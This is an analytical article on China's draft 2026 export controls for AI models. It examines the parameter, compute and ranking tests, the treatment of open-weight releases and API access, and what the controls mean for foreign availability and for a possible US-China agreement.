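In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries set no date for the final version.

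The announcement also created a duty that took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the Ministry of Commerce, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. Four situations require registration:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing someone abroad to use it
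- a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control, or makes the owner a foreign party
- any other case in which the ministry has told a company to register.

The company has to report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value to the ministry. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The announcement mentions no approval step or waiting period, so for now the ministry is mainly collecting information.

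The case of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, probably influenced the rule on changes of control. Rong (荣, 2026) recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and that Meta announced a deal that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Under the draft, a similar company would have to register before a sale if its technology was on the list.

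### The three tests for a restricted model

Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category, but they can apply for a licence to export restricted ones. According to Rong, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

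The first threshold is the one BIS used in ECCN 4E091. The third test can cover a strong model whose developer used less computation. However, Rong does not name the ranking officials would use, and different indices rank models differently.

The ranking also changes as developers anywhere release better models, so a Chinese model can drop out of the top ten. If it is also small enough, the controls no longer apply to it. This is a little like the 2025 American exemption, which could also rise with the market. But a ranking can fill up with closed models that nobody can download, so falling out of the top ten doesn't prove that buyers have an alternative.

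A model with 2 trillion parameters, by contrast, stays restricted however old it gets, unless the ministries change the entry. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised that the ministry would remove technology that is no longer advanced, but described no procedure by which an exporter could demand this. Part 768 gives American exporters such a procedure for some items.

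The draft also prohibits exporting models of any size trained on what China classes as "core data" and restricts exporting those trained on "important data", according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to the state broadcaster.

Two further entries in the draft deal with hacking. One prohibits the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other restricts the export of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. The ministry's reason, similar to the one BIS gave in 2025, is that hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems.

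It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as malicious-code technology. Many strong coding models can write some exploits, so under a broad reading the ban would cover exports that the three tests only restrict. The spokesperson said companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely, which suggests the ministry intends the ban to cover specialised tools.

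### What counts as an export

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table gives the ministry's answers for a restricted model once the catalogue takes effect.

| How a company supplies the model abroad | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or other online service | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of the model |
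| By installing it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| By installing it elsewhere abroad | Export, licence needed |
| By publishing it for the first time | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| By sharing technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

China's draft would control the export of weights but let a Chinese company keep serving foreign customers from its own servers without a licence. BIS's 2025 rule also distinguished between weights and access, but the Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic did not.

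AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington. The spokesperson called it a routine update aimed at no particular country. The exceptions are consistent with the government wanting Chinese companies to keep selling AI abroad without handing over the underlying technology.

### Would a developer need a licence to publish?

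The announcement excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. The exclusion clearly covers Kimi K3 and the other models whose weights were online by October, but it is unclear whether it would cover models released later.

The spokesperson said that new open-source releases of AI technology would be among several kinds of export that qualify for automatic licences and similar measures, so a company could in most cases go ahead as soon as it had filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) reports the same distinction between past and future releases.

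A Chinese developer would therefore need a licence to publish a new model that meets one of the three tests, while an American developer needs none. The practical difference is small while China grants the licences automatically, but it would become large if the ministry began to examine applications. The ministry would already have the legal requirement in place, whereas BIS would have to amend section 734.7 before it could require a licence to publish.

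The more natural reading of "already" is that a model's first publication counts as the export and everything after it is excluded. The word could also limit the exclusion to models published by a particular date, so that later models would stay under control even after release. That would achieve very little, because Chinese companies would need permission to send abroad a file that anyone there could download.

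Models built on published ones are a harder case. If a Chinese company trains Kimi K3 further and does not publish the new weights, sending them to a foreign customer would seem to require a licence, because the model still has 2.8 trillion parameters. BIS exempted small modifications of published models in 2025, but neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers include a similar exemption.

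So far, the registration duty does not seem to have stopped open releases. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, but its account favours the government's position and does not name the models. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement, is firmer evidence. That model is built on K3 and so exceeds the size test.

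### Applying the tests to recent models

Neither Kimi model probably reached 10^26 training operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total. If DeepSeek trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba reported for Qwen3, it could reach 10^26 only by using about 460 billion parameters for each token:

10^26 / (6 × 3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.6 × 10^11

That would be 29 per cent of the model. DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 each used between 3 and 9 per cent, so V4-Pro is very unlikely to have used close to 29 per cent.

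| Model | 10^26 operations | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Probably not | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, in July | Already public, so excluded |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably not | Yes, built on K3 | Yes, second on one index | Published after the announcement, now public |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Very unlikely | No, 1.6 trillion | Yes, according to Rong | Already public, so excluded |
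| ERNIE 5.0 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Closed, so restricted |

*China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among model families on several composite benchmarks. K3 could rank lower in a list of individual models, because one family may include several strong models.

The compute test adds nothing for the three published models, since the other two tests already cover them. It could matter later if a Chinese developer trained a smaller model for much longer. The size and ranking tests also cover different models. DeepSeek could avoid the size test by staying below 2 trillion parameters, but it would drop out of the top ten only if its model were weaker or its competitors' models were better.

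The draft controls would change the treatment of only one model in the table, ERNIE 5.0 from the Chinese company Baidu. It is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it in a foreign customer's data centre. Rong's other example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, but the exclusion covers its open version.

### Open release in Chinese policy

According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options discussed were as strict as a ban on public release. Later that month, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

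Reuters published its story nine days before Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of both openness and control. Open models also serve Chinese foreign policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* links them to official promises to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities, and cites a Chinese academic article that treats open models as a form of "digital public good". In October the Commerce Ministry promised to make technology exports easier for cooperation within the World AI Cooperation Organization.

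CNAS introduced its October article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by saying that the draft signalled a "potential shift" in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. Webster had noted in August that people had been predicting a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but that open releases had continued.

Moonshot's November release fits Webster's observation. CNAS is right that something has changed in law, though, because the draft would require permission for publication. The draft is still much milder than the ban officials discussed in July. Yuyuan Tantian cites two lawyers who took part in the consultations as saying that officials revised the AI entries as the industry developed and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The companies may have talked the ministry out of a ban, or the ministry may never have intended one.

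Automatic licensing still gives the government advance notice of each release. It may also discourage a company from publishing a model that officials are known to dislike, even if they never refuse a license. A count of published models would not show either effect.

### What a Chinese restriction would do to foreign availability

If Beijing stopped granting the licences and Chinese companies published no more models that met any of the tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available. Every American closed model that it can replace today would still have a foreign equivalent, so an export control on any of those models would deny buyers no more than it would today.

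The effect would fall on newer American models. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro's lag was 93 days on 3 December, and without a better open model it would grow by a day every day. If American open models stayed as far behind as Amazon's Ergo was at release, one of them would match K3.1 Pro around 23 February 2027, when the lag had reached 175 days. The lag would then stay at about six months.

This estimate assumes that American companies would publish at the same pace without Chinese competitors. They might slow down, since Ergo was released partly to offer an alternative to Chinese models. Or they might speed up to win the users those competitors left behind.

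Foreign availability in the strict sense excludes American models, so it would stay at K3.1 Pro's level until Mistral or another company outside the United States published a better open-weight model.

Even a strict Chinese rule would leave a steady supply of weaker open models. A company could still publish a model that had fewer than 2 trillion parameters, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and ranked outside the top ten. The ranking limit would rise as the best models improved, and how far open models lagged behind them would depend on how quickly new models pushed older ones out of the top ten.

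Beijing could still reduce the foreign availability of closed Chinese models. If it refused Baidu a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 abroad, a foreign buyer could not run the model on its own servers. The buyer could still use it online, but Baidu could see the requests and cut off access. The model could then be only a partial substitute for an American equivalent whose weights were under export control.

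The draft alone would not have ended a finding of availability under the old statute, which let the Secretary of Commerce disregard a supplier country's ineffective restrictions. A restriction does not limit supply if it lets a developer publish to the whole world with an automatic licence. An American official would need evidence that Beijing was refusing licences, or that companies had stopped publishing because of them.

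### Parallel controls and an agreement

China's draft suggests that a supplier might restrict exports for its own reasons, without the negotiations that the 1979 Act called for. The effect on buyers could be similar to that of a negotiated agreement, but China would have made no promise to the United States and could relax its controls whenever it wanted more foreign users.

Model release does not seem to have been prominent when Xi and President Trump met in Washington in September. On 24 September, as the summit opened, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention". In October the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. The spokesperson did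 not propose limits on model release, though the statement leaves room for talks about it.

If the two governments tried to agree on restricting open releases, China would already have most of the legal means to do so. It could make its automatic licences conditional on a safety test or stop granting them for certain models. The United States does not require a licence to publish weights, so it would have to ask China to restrict open releases that American companies remained free to make.

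The two governments might find it easier to agree on a narrow class of models, such as those that can break into well-defended networks without human help. Both have named cyberattacks as a reason for control, and both could be targets. They would have to agree on a test and run it before release. Each could easily see whether the other's companies had published a model that broke the agreement, but neither could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

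An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also not cover developers in other countries. France, for example, would not be obliged to stop Mistral from publishing a model stronger than Large 4. A CoCom-style arrangement for weights would need to include France, and eventually every country with a company able to train a model of that class.
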